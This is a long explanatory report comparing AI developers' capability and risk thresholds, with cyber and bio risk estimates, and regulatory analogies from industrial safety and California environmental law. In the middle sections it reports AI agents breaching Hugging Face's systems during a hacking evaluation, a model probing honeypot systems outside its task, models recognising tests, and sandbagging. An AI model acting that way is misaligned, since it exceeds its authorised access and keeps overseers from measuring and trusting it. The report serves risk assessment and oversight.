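| AI research | High: as useful as a good mid-career engineer for every researcher. Critical: fully automated research | Critical levels for AI research, and a Tracked level for stealth and awareness of its own situation | AI doubles the overall rate of AI progress |
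| What leads to new tests | A new frontier model for release, a much stronger agent, a major change in how people can use a model, or an unexpected jump in ability | First release of a frontier model, or a later version with materially greater ability that could undermine the earlier safety argument | Periodic reports on all deployed models, with extra updates on individual ones |

Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In OpenAI's terms, that is roughly High but not Critical for biology. It is easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one, because a single success is enough to show it, while a failure may only mean that the evaluators prompted the model badly.

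Anthropic and OpenAI set different thresholds for how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's is met when AI contributes enough to compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April 2026 it specified that it meant overall progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Productivity could double without doubling the pace of progress if, for instance, researchers had to wait for chips to run their experiments. One of OpenAI's signs of the Critical level is a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A threefold acceleration would therefore meet Anthropic's threshold but would be too slow to meet OpenAI's.

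OpenAI calls a sustained fivefold speedup in progress a lagging indicator. After three months at that pace, the company would already have made what used to be 15 months' worth of progress. Its other sign, a superhuman research agent, could give an earlier warning, but somebody would have to decide what counts as superhuman.

The same words also have different meanings.

| Word | One meaning | Another meaning |
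|---|---|---|
| Critical | OpenAI: the upper of two levels, which requires safeguards even during development | Google DeepMind: the main danger level, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm |
| Tracked | OpenAI: a field of risk, such as cybersecurity | Google DeepMind: a level of ability below Critical |
| High | OpenAI: the lower of two danger levels | EU AI Act: "high-impact" capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models |

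Google DeepMind's Critical level is closer in purpose to OpenAI's High level than to OpenAI's Critical level. OpenAI's policy requires a halt to development at Critical until the company has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. At the Critical level for misuse, Google DeepMind's policy requires adequate safeguards on the model's use before external release, but not before internal use or further development. Anthropic's policy leaves the company free to pause development even where the policy does not require it.

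The rules for new tests matter most when a developer improves a model in small steps. Ten updates that each make a model 3 percent better at some task together make it 34 percent better, even if no single update looks important. Google DeepMind compares each new version with the last one that had a full assessment, so small gains add up until they trigger another. OpenAI covers updates with "unexpectedly significant" increases but does not say what it compares them with. Anthropic used to test at fixed intervals, which it extended from three to six months in 2024. Regular testing picks up gradual change, though six months is a long time at the pace of the hacking scores above.

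### GPT-6 Astra reaches Critical

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it concluded that Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so.

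A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention. So does a model that can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it discovered and used two zero-days in the process. In expert-led sessions, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to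 go from an ordinary user account to full control.

This is strong evidence of dangerous ability, though it does not quite match the definition. The published examples cover a few kinds of software, while the threshold asks for "many" critical systems and "all severity levels". OpenAI judged the evidence as a whole, as its policy allows, and erring towards caution seems right. Later results make that judgement look better. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November and also rated it Critical. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox. It also helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Those numbers don't show how much the researchers guided the model.

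The rating describes what Astra can do with the right tools and access. OpenAI trained the public version, which most customers use, to refuse harmful requests and reserved the advanced abilities for vetted users.

In practice, OpenAI's Critical threshold led to a delay of several weeks. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said on August 18 that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. According to *Safety overview* (2026), it restarted that run on August 28 and released Astra on September 3. OpenAI had promised in its 2025 policy to update the policy before any model reached Critical, but in mid-August it still described the revision as future work, so it was applying the limit while still writing the standard for it. The precautions did take real resources,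 since OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computation as the work it monitors.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on something closer to a complete attack, which takes 32 steps on a simulated network. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version did so in 6 of 10.

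With ten attempts each, the improvement could be luck. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. The first result matters more for a threshold, because an attacker who succeeds in 3 attempts out of 10 has an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, provided that the failures don't alert anyone.

Long tests like this one can also make dangerous abilities seem to appear suddenly. If a model has the same chance p of completing each step, and a single failure ends the attempt, its chance of completing all 32 steps is p³².

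| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | 3 percent |
| 96.3 percent | 30 percent |
| 98.4 percent | 60 percent |

This is only approximate, because a real model can often recover from a mistake. But a small gain in the success rate on each step, from 96.3 to 98.4 percent, is enough to double the number of completed attacks. Evaluators who record only whether the model finished will see almost no progress until shortly before it can finish regularly. They get an earlier warning if they also record how far each attempt went.

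### Late results and low scores

Capability tests need a model, so their results come during training at the earliest. Developers can test intermediate versions, and OpenAI's policy provides for this when the company expects a severe risk before release. But a model can do harm before its test results are available. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, the public model repository, during an evaluation meant to measure hacking ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that monitoring was not running on the model responsible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

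OpenAI has since changed when it applies safeguards. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that frontier training should take place without live internet access, and that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release. These measures reduce the harm a model can do before anyone knows its abilities.

Evaluators are also running out of hard tasks. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR says its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. A perfect score, like Astra's on ExploitBench, shows only that the model is at least as good as the test can measure, so two models with perfect scores may differ greatly in ability.

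Preparing longer tasks takes a lot of expert time. Suppose METR wanted 50 tasks that each take an expert a month, or 160 hours, and asked three experts to do each one to establish how long it takes. That would be 24,000 hours, about 12 years of one person's work, and models would keep improving in the meantime.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation in the Hugging Face incident and added "honeypots", security systems that a model could attack instead of solving the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to access them in 56 percent of the tests that simulated the evaluation, while Astra never did. Astra may be much better behaved, as OpenAI believes, but it may also be better at spotting a trap. The score alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

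When a model recognises that it is being tested, a test of ability suffers less than a test of behaviour. The model only has to avoid a honeypot to look safe, but to look weak on a hacking test it has to fail deliberately, which evaluators call sandbagging. OpenAI's policy is to respond to sandbagging either by finding a way of testing that overcomes it or by assuming a conservative upper bound for what the model could really do.

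Most low scores probably occur because the evaluators did not get the best out of the model. Anthropic found in its 2024 review that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. A model that succeeds 20 percent of the time on one attempt has an 89 percent chance of at least one success in ten. Repeated attempts help an attacker most where a failed attempt has little consequence and success is obvious, as in much of hacking. They help less in biology, where each attempt can take weeks of laboratory work.

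Evaluators also have to remove the model's refusals, since an attacker may well do the same. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200 of computation. OpenAI tests a version that hardly ever refuses, with the best settings and tools available. It still treats each result as a lower bound, because somebody may later build better tools for the same model. A model can therefore cross a threshold after its release without any change to its weights.

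Finally, the companies assess their own models. The Michael Dukakis Institute notes that Critical is a threshold on OpenAI's own scale and that OpenAI did the assessment itself. The institute also credits OpenAI with disclosing facts against its own interest. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, approves of the new Tracked levels but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

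A company has an obvious incentive to grade its own models leniently. It can also have an incentive to overstate their capabilities, since a "Critical" rating is good advertising for a product like GPT-6 Cyber, whose customers are looking for flaws. The same company sets the threshold, grades the test and decides what happens next. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide, with oversight from a board committee.

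### Changing who has to prove what

Developers can deal with much of this uncertainty by treating a model as dangerous until they can rule that out, rather than waiting for proof. By December 2025 OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach the High capability level in cybersecurity, and its announcement of August 7 rested on what it could not rule out. A weak test helps a developer when a model counts as safe until a test shows otherwise. This approach removes that advantage, because a weak test rules out very little.

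Anthropic did something similar for AI research. Under its earlier policy, if a model crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, the company had to write a case explaining the risks of misaligned goals and what it had done about them. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that a crossing was getting harder to rule out with confidence and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It had already promised to write a report on sabotage risk for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, rather than rely on the determination.

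Precaution also produces more false alarms, and how much harm they do depends on the safeguard. Writing another risk report adds little to the expense of training a frontier model, but keeping a useful model from hospitals or security teams for a year is a significant loss.

Developers can add a wider margin most easily if they plan for it before training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed requiring companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass each agreed level of capability. InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) says that the criteria for the first level would focus on whether people can still monitor a model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. The levels would be based partly on prediction error, which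 developers can forecast before a run, so they would know roughly when they had to demonstrate their safeguards. But according to InfoCom, Pachocki acknowledges that prediction error is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

Outside testing addresses the conflict of interest most directly. The UK institute's range is useful partly because the model's developer does not write the tasks. The classified American benchmark goes further because the government also sets the passing score. In its policy, OpenAI promises independent evaluation for deployments that warrant deeper testing, but only "when available and feasible". Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic picks the reviewers, and the trust must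 approve them.

Toh and Jain would have an independent body certify models against published tests. They consider self-assessment fast but unverified, and legal thresholds authoritative but slow and coarse. A certifier would at least make one company's "Critical" level comparable with another's. It would still need access to versions of the models that don't refuse requests, enough time to draw out their best performance, and new tasks whenever the old ones became too easy.

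## Can the estimated risk itself be the threshold?

A capability test doesn't show how many people are likely to die because of a model. That also depends on who wants to misuse the model and what other obstacles they face. A risk threshold is defined by the probability and severity of the harm itself, such as a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of an event that kills at least 50 people.

### The lines other industries use

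One such pair isn't enough, because a 1 in 5,000 chance of 50,000 deaths is far worse than the same chance of 50. Regulators of dangerous industries therefore draw a line on a graph called an F-N curve. F is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N people or more, and the highest tolerable F falls as N rises:

F = k / N^a

The constant k sets how strict the line is overall, and the exponent a sets how steeply it falls.

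The figures of 50 deaths and 1 in 5,000 come from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), published by Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). It treats an accident with 50 or more deaths at a single major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, extended this point to a line with a = 1, so accidents that kill ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. Dutch authorities long used a = 2 as a guide value for hazardous plants, so ten times as many deaths required a frequency a hundred times lower.

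| Deaths, at least | British line, 0.01 / N | Dutch line, 0.001 / N² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 trillion |

On the British line, the number of deaths multiplied by the annual frequency is always 0.01. The Dutch line reflects the view that one accident with 500 deaths is worse than ten accidents with 50 each. HSE noted that researchers had questioned building this extra weight on large accidents into the formula, and came to prefer the plain expected number of deaths. This dispute is fairly technical for chemical plants, but AI scenarios can involve many more deaths, and at 100,000 deaths the frequencies on the two lines differ by a factor of a million.

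HSE based its figure on the case of the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, not on a theory of acceptable risk. Parliament discussed reports on the danger there, and after some improvements ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable. Anyone who applies the figure to AI is therefore relying on a political judgement about one industrial area, and HSE warns that the criterion may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

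HSE also has a lower line, below which a risk is broadly acceptable. Above the upper line, a risk is unacceptable whatever the benefits, except in rare cases. Between the two, the operator must keep the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) by adding safety measures until their cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In the withdrawn guidance, the lower line for multiple deaths was a hundredth of the upper one, at 1 in 500,000 a year for 50 deaths. In the terms used here, the upper line is a limit and the lower one works much like a trigger.

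Other criteria limit the risk to each individual. HSE's upper limits on the yearly risk of death are 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public, and it regards 1 in a million as very low. Koessler and colleagues report the same figures for the public, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, for British nuclear plants. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour.

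These numbers transfer badly to AI. A chemical plant endangers its neighbours, while a widely available model may endanger everyone a little. If all 8 billion people faced a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000, about 800,000 would die each year, and a risk of one in a million would mean 8,000 deaths. At the aviation target of one catastrophe per billion hours of use, a model that 100 million people each used for an hour a day would cause more than 36 catastrophes a year.

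The 50-death figure is the most usable of these criteria, but it is probably too lenient for a new model. HSE had in mind cases such as a chemical site that continues to operate next to a housing estate, whereas an unreleased model is more like proposed housing near a plant. HSE is stricter about proposed housing because refusing permission for something that doesn't exist yet does relatively little harm. It generally advises against such housing when a resident's yearly risk of death would be above 1 in 100,000, a tenth of its ordinary limit for the public.

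### An estimate for an invented release

Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of a model that could help with a kind of attack that kills about 50 people. Its analysts estimate that 1,000 people worldwide want to carry out such an attack and that 1 percent of them try each year, or 10 attempts a year. The model would raise each attempt's chance of success from 0.01 percent to 0.011 percent.

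The added risk per year is roughly

would-be attackers × share who try × added chance of success

or 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.00001 = 0.0001. That is 1 in 10,000, half of what HSE would tolerate from an industrial site, so the company could go ahead. (The ten attempts already carried a risk of 1 in 1,000 without the model. HSE's criterion applies to one site's own risk, so the comparison here uses only what the model adds.)

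| Change to the estimate | Added risk per year | Compared with 1 in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | Half |
| 100 would-be attackers | 1 in 100,000 | A twentieth |
| 10,000 would-be attackers | 1 in 1,000 | Five times |
| Added chance of 0.01 percent per attempt | 1 in 1,000 | Five times |
| The model also doubles the number who try | 1 in 830 | Six times |

A tenfold change in one input is enough to reverse the conclusion, and nobody can estimate the number of would-be attackers to within a factor of ten. The added chance of success is hardly better known. In the table it ranges from 10 to 100 percent of the original chance, and the laboratory trial with novices could rule out neither a 10 percent improvement nor a near doubling. The last row is easy to overlook because the formula assumes that the model doesn't change the number of attempts. If easier attacks attract more attackers,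 risk can rise a lot even when each attempt is only slightly more likely to succeed.

The company also has to decide which summary of its uncertainty to compare with the line. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the true value of each of the three inputs is within a factor of ten of its estimate. If the errors are independent and symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the 90 percent range for the added risk runs from about 1 in 540,000 to 1 in 185. The median is still 1 in 10,000, but the mean is about 1 in 530, because high values raise a mean much more than low values reduce it. The release therefore passes if the company uses the median, even though the mean is nine times over the line. The mean is the better guide for a decision about a single release, but a rule that specifies only "estimated risk" lets the developer choose which to use.

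The choice of threshold matters even more. The Dutch threshold would allow a risk of 1 in 2.5 million, and the release's estimated risk is 250 times that even with the original, favourable inputs.

### Using the estimate to set a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues propose that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds, because risk estimates are so unreliable. They think an estimate can also be one consideration among several in an individual decision, and that it should count for more if estimates become more reliable.

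A risk model links the two kinds of threshold by mapping how a model's abilities could lead to harm. Developers work backwards through it from the risk limit to a capability threshold. In the invented case, with ten attempts a year and a limit of 1 in 5,000, the chance of success per attempt can rise by 0.002 percentage points. That is a fifth of the original chance, so a model would reach the capability threshold if it made attackers 20 percent more likely to succeed.

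This has several advantages over choosing a capability threshold by intuition. Expected deaths or dollars can be compared across types of risk, so a company can check that it isn't accepting a hundred times more risk from hacking than from biology. The company also commits to a threshold before it sees the results, when it has less reason to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies seemed to ask mostly whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that was. Thresholds set without considering likelihood can be needlessly strict.

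However, a threshold derived from a risk limit may be impossible to test. In the laboratory trial, an improvement of a fifth would have raised the novices' success rate from 6.6 to 7.9 percent. A trial would need about 6,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. Evaluators will have to use a coarser threshold and a wide margin, or rely on written tests whose connection to real attacks is uncertain.

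Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, make seven recommendations for people who set such limits:

- leave a margin of safety for errors in estimates and safeguards
- test dual-use abilities, including how abilities and models interact
- compare each model with a suitable base case, to tell minimal increases in risk from substantial ones
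- quantify the likelihood and impact of harm
- add qualitative assessment
- map likelihood against severity to find the intolerable combinations
- involve many kinds of stakeholders in setting the thresholds, and expect developers to show affirmatively that their models are safe

Raman and colleagues prefer "good, not perfect" thresholds to waiting for better data, but their definition of intolerable risk covers inequality and unwelcome changes in values and social norms as well as deaths and economic loss. An F-N curve can't represent a change in social norms, and it isn't clear what frequency would make one intolerable. Such harms have to be judged almost entirely by the qualitative assessment.

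### Estimates for biology

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) is the most developed example of estimating risk from ability. It covers one scenario, in which an individual or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. Its model has six inputs: the number of people with a given level of training, the share who could make the virus in a laboratory, the share the authorities would catch or stop, the share who would try in a year, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

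Some of these can draw on data. Righetti starts from about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with science or engineering degrees and 200 million other people. Others are largely guesswork, such as the estimate that about 3 in 10 million of the biologists who could make a virus would try in a given year. Evidence for the guesses comes from case studies of past bioterrorism, comparisons with other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews.

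The model's AI threshold requires a randomised trial to find that an extra 10 percent of science graduates can make a virus as complex as influenza, and a panel of experts to judge AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory. A 10-point jump is large enough to test, unlike the 20 percent improvement above. Righetti estimates that about 1 percent of graduates could make such a virus today. A trial could detect a rise to 11 percent with roughly 85 people in each group, not many more than the real trial had.

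Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. A larger survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), asked 46 experts and 22 general forecasters about the risk of any human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Its AI scenario assumed that AI had several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

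| Estimate of the chance per year (90 percent range) | Without the AI abilities | With them | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 7 times |
| Righetti's reviewers, median | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 6 times |
| Larger survey, median expert | 0.3% | 1.5% | 5 times |

Righetti's increase corresponds to about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, before any safeguards. Estimates of the level of risk are very uncertain, with ranges that span a factor of 30 to 100, but estimates of the increase agree surprisingly well. This makes sense in Righetti's model, because the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic and the number of deaths are the same with and without AI, so errors in them cancel out of the ratio. A threshold such as "no more than double the present risk" would therefore rest on more reliable estimates than one such as "no more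 than 1 in 5,000", but it would also allow a lot of harm wherever the present risk is already high.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The three rows concern somewhat different events and abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the larger survey and also helped with Righetti's. People who read the same literature can also easily make the same mistake.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's later study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted the outcome of the novice trial before seeing it. Superforecasters came closer than specialists in biosecurity or virology, which suggests that a risk model shouldn't rely on subject experts alone. After seeing the results and one another's forecasts, most participants slightly lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and the estimates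 moved closer together, though some of that may be conformity.

The forecasters also expected that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement in novices' success, the likelihood of an outbreak would only double. The simple formula in the invented case would have multiplied the risk by five. The forecasters' answer is probably closer to the truth, because laboratory skill is only one of several obstacles. This is a reason not to put trial results directly into such a formula.

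### Estimates for hacking

Cyberattacks happen constantly, so a risk model for them should have more data. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable groups. For each kind, it multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. The chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, as in the earlier example of a biological attack.

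The team first estimated these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI. Then it asked experts how the quantities would change if a model could solve a given task from Cybench or BountyBench, two hacking benchmarks. Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a degree of confidence in that range. The experts then discussed their answers and estimated again. Finally, the team drew many random values from the experts' ranges and combined them into a distribution of yearly losses.

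Estimating risk this way is slow. Each expert had to give 50 estimates for a single scenario, and only 9 of the 43 experts the team approached took part. They estimated the risk for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For the other eight scenarios, the team used a language model to simulate five different experts, and one human specialist looked for implausible values.

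In the models, AI at the ability level of late 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. That result depends mostly on the language model's estimates, which are hard to trust. In the one scenario where both humans and the language model gave estimates, the language model's figures for the chance of completing a step were within 6 percent of the humans' on average. Its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower, and the humans' figure for the overall increase in risk could be more than ten times larger. AI seemed to reduce the risk in the other two scenarios, partly because the language model gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which removed the high values and lowered the average.

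The human experts had trouble too. One gave a figure that was a third of the baseline they had been told to start from, and another gave the same answer for every task, however hard. Murray and colleagues recommend against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They see value in publishing the numbers because two experts who disagree about a risk can then find out whether they disagree about the number of attackers or the damage each one does.

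Multiplying the chances of each step can also understate the risk when the steps are not independent. Suppose an attack has five steps and one attacker in ten can manage each. If the steps are independent, one attempt in 100,000 gets through all five, but if the same tenth of attackers can manage every step, one in ten does. Murray and colleagues handle this by asking for the chance of each step given success at the one before. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that most current models assume their inputs are independent. The paper, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, adds that data on attacks without AI, the baseline for measuring its contribution, will become scarce as attackers adopt it for routine work. Researchers may then only be able to measure that contribution through experiments with recruited participants.

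### What the European code asks for

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the AI Act's duties. For models with systemic risk, it comes close to what Koessler and colleagues proposed. Developers who sign it define measurable tiers for each systemic risk they have identified, including at least one tier above any the model has reached. They must describe the tiers by capabilities and may add risk estimates or other measures. If tiers don't suit a particular risk, the developer can use other criteria and explain why.

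The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for possible errors. It may develop, sell or use the model only if the answer is yes. This makes the acceptance decision a limit on training as well as release.

Signatories also have to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but a word such as "moderate" can serve as the estimate. The Code sets no acceptable level of risk. One company could tolerate a 1 in 100 chance of a disaster and another 1 in a million, and each could justify its choice in its own framework. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code also requires "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and that experts don't agree on what the state of the art is.

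### Can anyone estimate the risk of something that has never happened?

No one has started an epidemic with an AI model's help, so there is no past frequency from which to estimate the risk. Raman and colleagues accept that estimates for rare or new catastrophes may give a very broad range instead of a clear threshold. Critics of risk thresholds conclude that the estimates are guesses stated with false precision, and that regulators should rely on things they can measure.

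The usual reply is that every other threshold depends on the same guess about risk. Raman and colleagues note that capability thresholds implicitly set a tolerance for risk. In the invented case, a company that stopped only at models that double an attacker's chances would be accepting an added risk of up to 1 in 1,000 a year, even if it never calculated that figure. If there were 100 attempts a year instead of 10, it would be accepting up to 1 in 100. A legislature that sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is likewise assuming something about the danger from models below it.

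This reply is right that nobody can avoid the estimate, and therefore that writing it down is better than hiding it, but it doesn't follow that the law should depend on the written number. A legislature makes its hidden guess once, for everybody, whereas a risk threshold needs a new estimate for every release, and the developer who wants to release the model usually supplies it. If the honest estimate is 1 in 4,000, just over HSE's limit, lowering two of the inputs by 15 percent each brings it to about 1 in 5,500, and no inspector could prove either change wrong. If the developer understated training compute by the same amount, chip records would at least contradict it.

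Other industries also estimate the risk of disasters they have never seen. No aircraft type flies a billion hours before its approval, so engineers estimate the risk of a catastrophic failure by combining the failure rates of parts. American nuclear regulators applied this method to whole reactors in 1975. But pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to count the failures. AI developers also face attackers who look for the weakest point in a design, and a general-purpose model can fail in ways that nobody has listed. The method needs a fairly complete list of failures, so its record with reactors and aircraft is only modest support for using it on AI.

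HSE limits the concentration of many workplace chemicals in the air because nobody knows how the chance of disease depends on long-term exposure. Where it can find a level with no observed harm, it applies a safety factor to that level to set the limit. Where it judges that there is no identifiable safe level and the effects are serious, it sets a maximum that industry can reasonably achieve and requires employers to go as far below it as is practicable. The AI equivalent of these limits is a capability threshold with a wide margin. HSE uses concentration limits alongside explicit risk limits for major accidents.

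The uncertainty also matters less for the largest harms. If a single release caused the whole increase in Righetti's model, it would add about 0.85 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic that would probably kill more than 100,000 people. Extrapolated to that many deaths, the British line is 1 in 10 million, so the release would still be over it if the estimate were 10,000 times too high. The risk without AI is also about 15,000 times the line, so a line drawn for single factories is probably too strict for a worldwide danger. But even if the line were much higher, a tenfold error in the estimate would not change whether the release is over it.

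For smaller harms, where a tenfold error would change the decision, regulators could have a public body make some of the guesses instead of developers. The number of would-be attackers and the share who try don't depend on whose model is under review, so a body with access to intelligence could estimate both once a year and give every company the same figures. Each developer would then have to estimate only the added chance of success, which is the part that tests and trials can provide some evidence about.

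## How much of a shared danger belongs to one run or release?

Suppose ten developers each release a model that adds a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe per year, and a regulator's threshold for significance is 0.5 percent per year. No single release reaches the threshold, but if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe in a given year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1 percent, twice the threshold.

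A rule that compares each release with what is already available has a similar problem. If the rule allows each new model to be up to 10 percent more dangerous than the existing ones, developers who all follow it can still multiply the danger by about 2.6 (1.1¹⁰) over ten successive releases, and by almost 11 over 25.

Lowering the line to 0.05 percent would work for ten equal developers but not for a hundred. A developer can also get under the original line by splitting a release that adds 0.8 percent into two that add 0.4 percent each.

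Environmental agencies have worked on this problem for decades, especially in California, where courts have ruled on many of their answers.

### California's rule for small shares of a large harm

Under the California Environmental Quality Act, a public agency must prepare an environmental impact report before it approves a project that may have a significant effect. It must then require any feasible measures that would reduce the effect. If the effect remains significant, the agency can still approve the project but must explain in writing why the benefits outweigh the damage. The threshold therefore mainly determines when these duties apply.

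A project's effect also counts as significant if its contribution to a larger harm is "cumulatively considerable", meaning considerable in light of other past, current and probable future projects. The Bay Area Air Quality Management District's *Draft Justification Report* (2022) breaks the analysis into four steps, which it applies to climate change:

1. Decide at what level the harm becomes significant. The district uses 1.5°C of global warming.
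2. Check whether the project would cause that much harm by itself. No building project could.
3. Check whether all the contributions together would cause it. They would.
4. Decide whether this project's contribution is considerable.

Each of the ten developers passes the second step, but their total at the third step is 1 percent, above the threshold of 0.5 percent. The regulator then has to decide whether each developer's 0.1 percent is a considerable contribution. The four steps don't settle that question, but a regulator who follows them won't stop at the second step.

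In 1998, California's Resources Agency tried to settle the fourth step by letting agencies ignore any contribution so small that conditions would be essentially the same without the project. The California Court of Appeal struck this down in *Communities for a Better Environment v. California Resources Agency* (2002), because comparing a project with the existing total makes the project look smaller as the problem gets worse. With a 1 percent cutoff, for example, an agency would ignore contributions of up to 10 tonnes when the total is 1,000 tonnes, and up to 100 tonnes when the total has grown to 10,000.

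The court relied on two earlier cases. In one, a city had dismissed a power plant's contribution to ozone because the plant would emit little compared with the county's other sources. In the other, a project would have added about 3 decibels of noise near schools where the noise was already at 72, above the recommended maximum of 70. Because the decibel scale is logarithmic, an increase of 3 means about twice as much sound energy.

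The court concluded that the worse the existing problem is, the lower the threshold for a new contribution should be, but that not every additional molecule is significant. The state's later climate rule, *Determining the Significance of Impacts from Greenhouse Gas Emissions* in the California Code of Regulations, allows a contribution to be considerable even if it looks small next to global emissions.

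### Zero, a fixed tonnage or a fair share

Agencies have tried several ways to decide which greenhouse gas emissions are considerable. The simplest is a zero threshold, which counts any emissions. The San Joaquin Valley Air Pollution Control District's *CEQA GHG Guidance* (2009) describes a working group's debate over this option. Supporters said that a zero threshold was easy to understand and that there was no scientific basis for treating any other level as harmless. Opponents replied that every project with emissions would then need a full report, and that agencies would have to approve most projects with a written justification because few could feasibly cut their emissions to zero. They also said there was no scientific basis for claiming that a single project measurably affects the climate.

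Both sides were right about the science, so it couldn't settle their disagreement. The practical objection would be even stronger for AI, because a threshold of zero would mean assessing more than a million uploaded models a year.

A fixed tonnage avoids this by exempting small projects. The Sacramento Metropolitan Air Quality Management District's *Justification for Greenhouse Gas Emissions Thresholds of Significance* (2014) recommended 10,000 tonnes of CO₂-equivalent a year for stationary sources such as factories, and 1,100 for housing and commercial development. The district wanted to review the projects that together produced at least 90 percent of new emissions and exempt the rest from the paperwork, without claiming that 1,100 tonnes would noticeably harm the climate.

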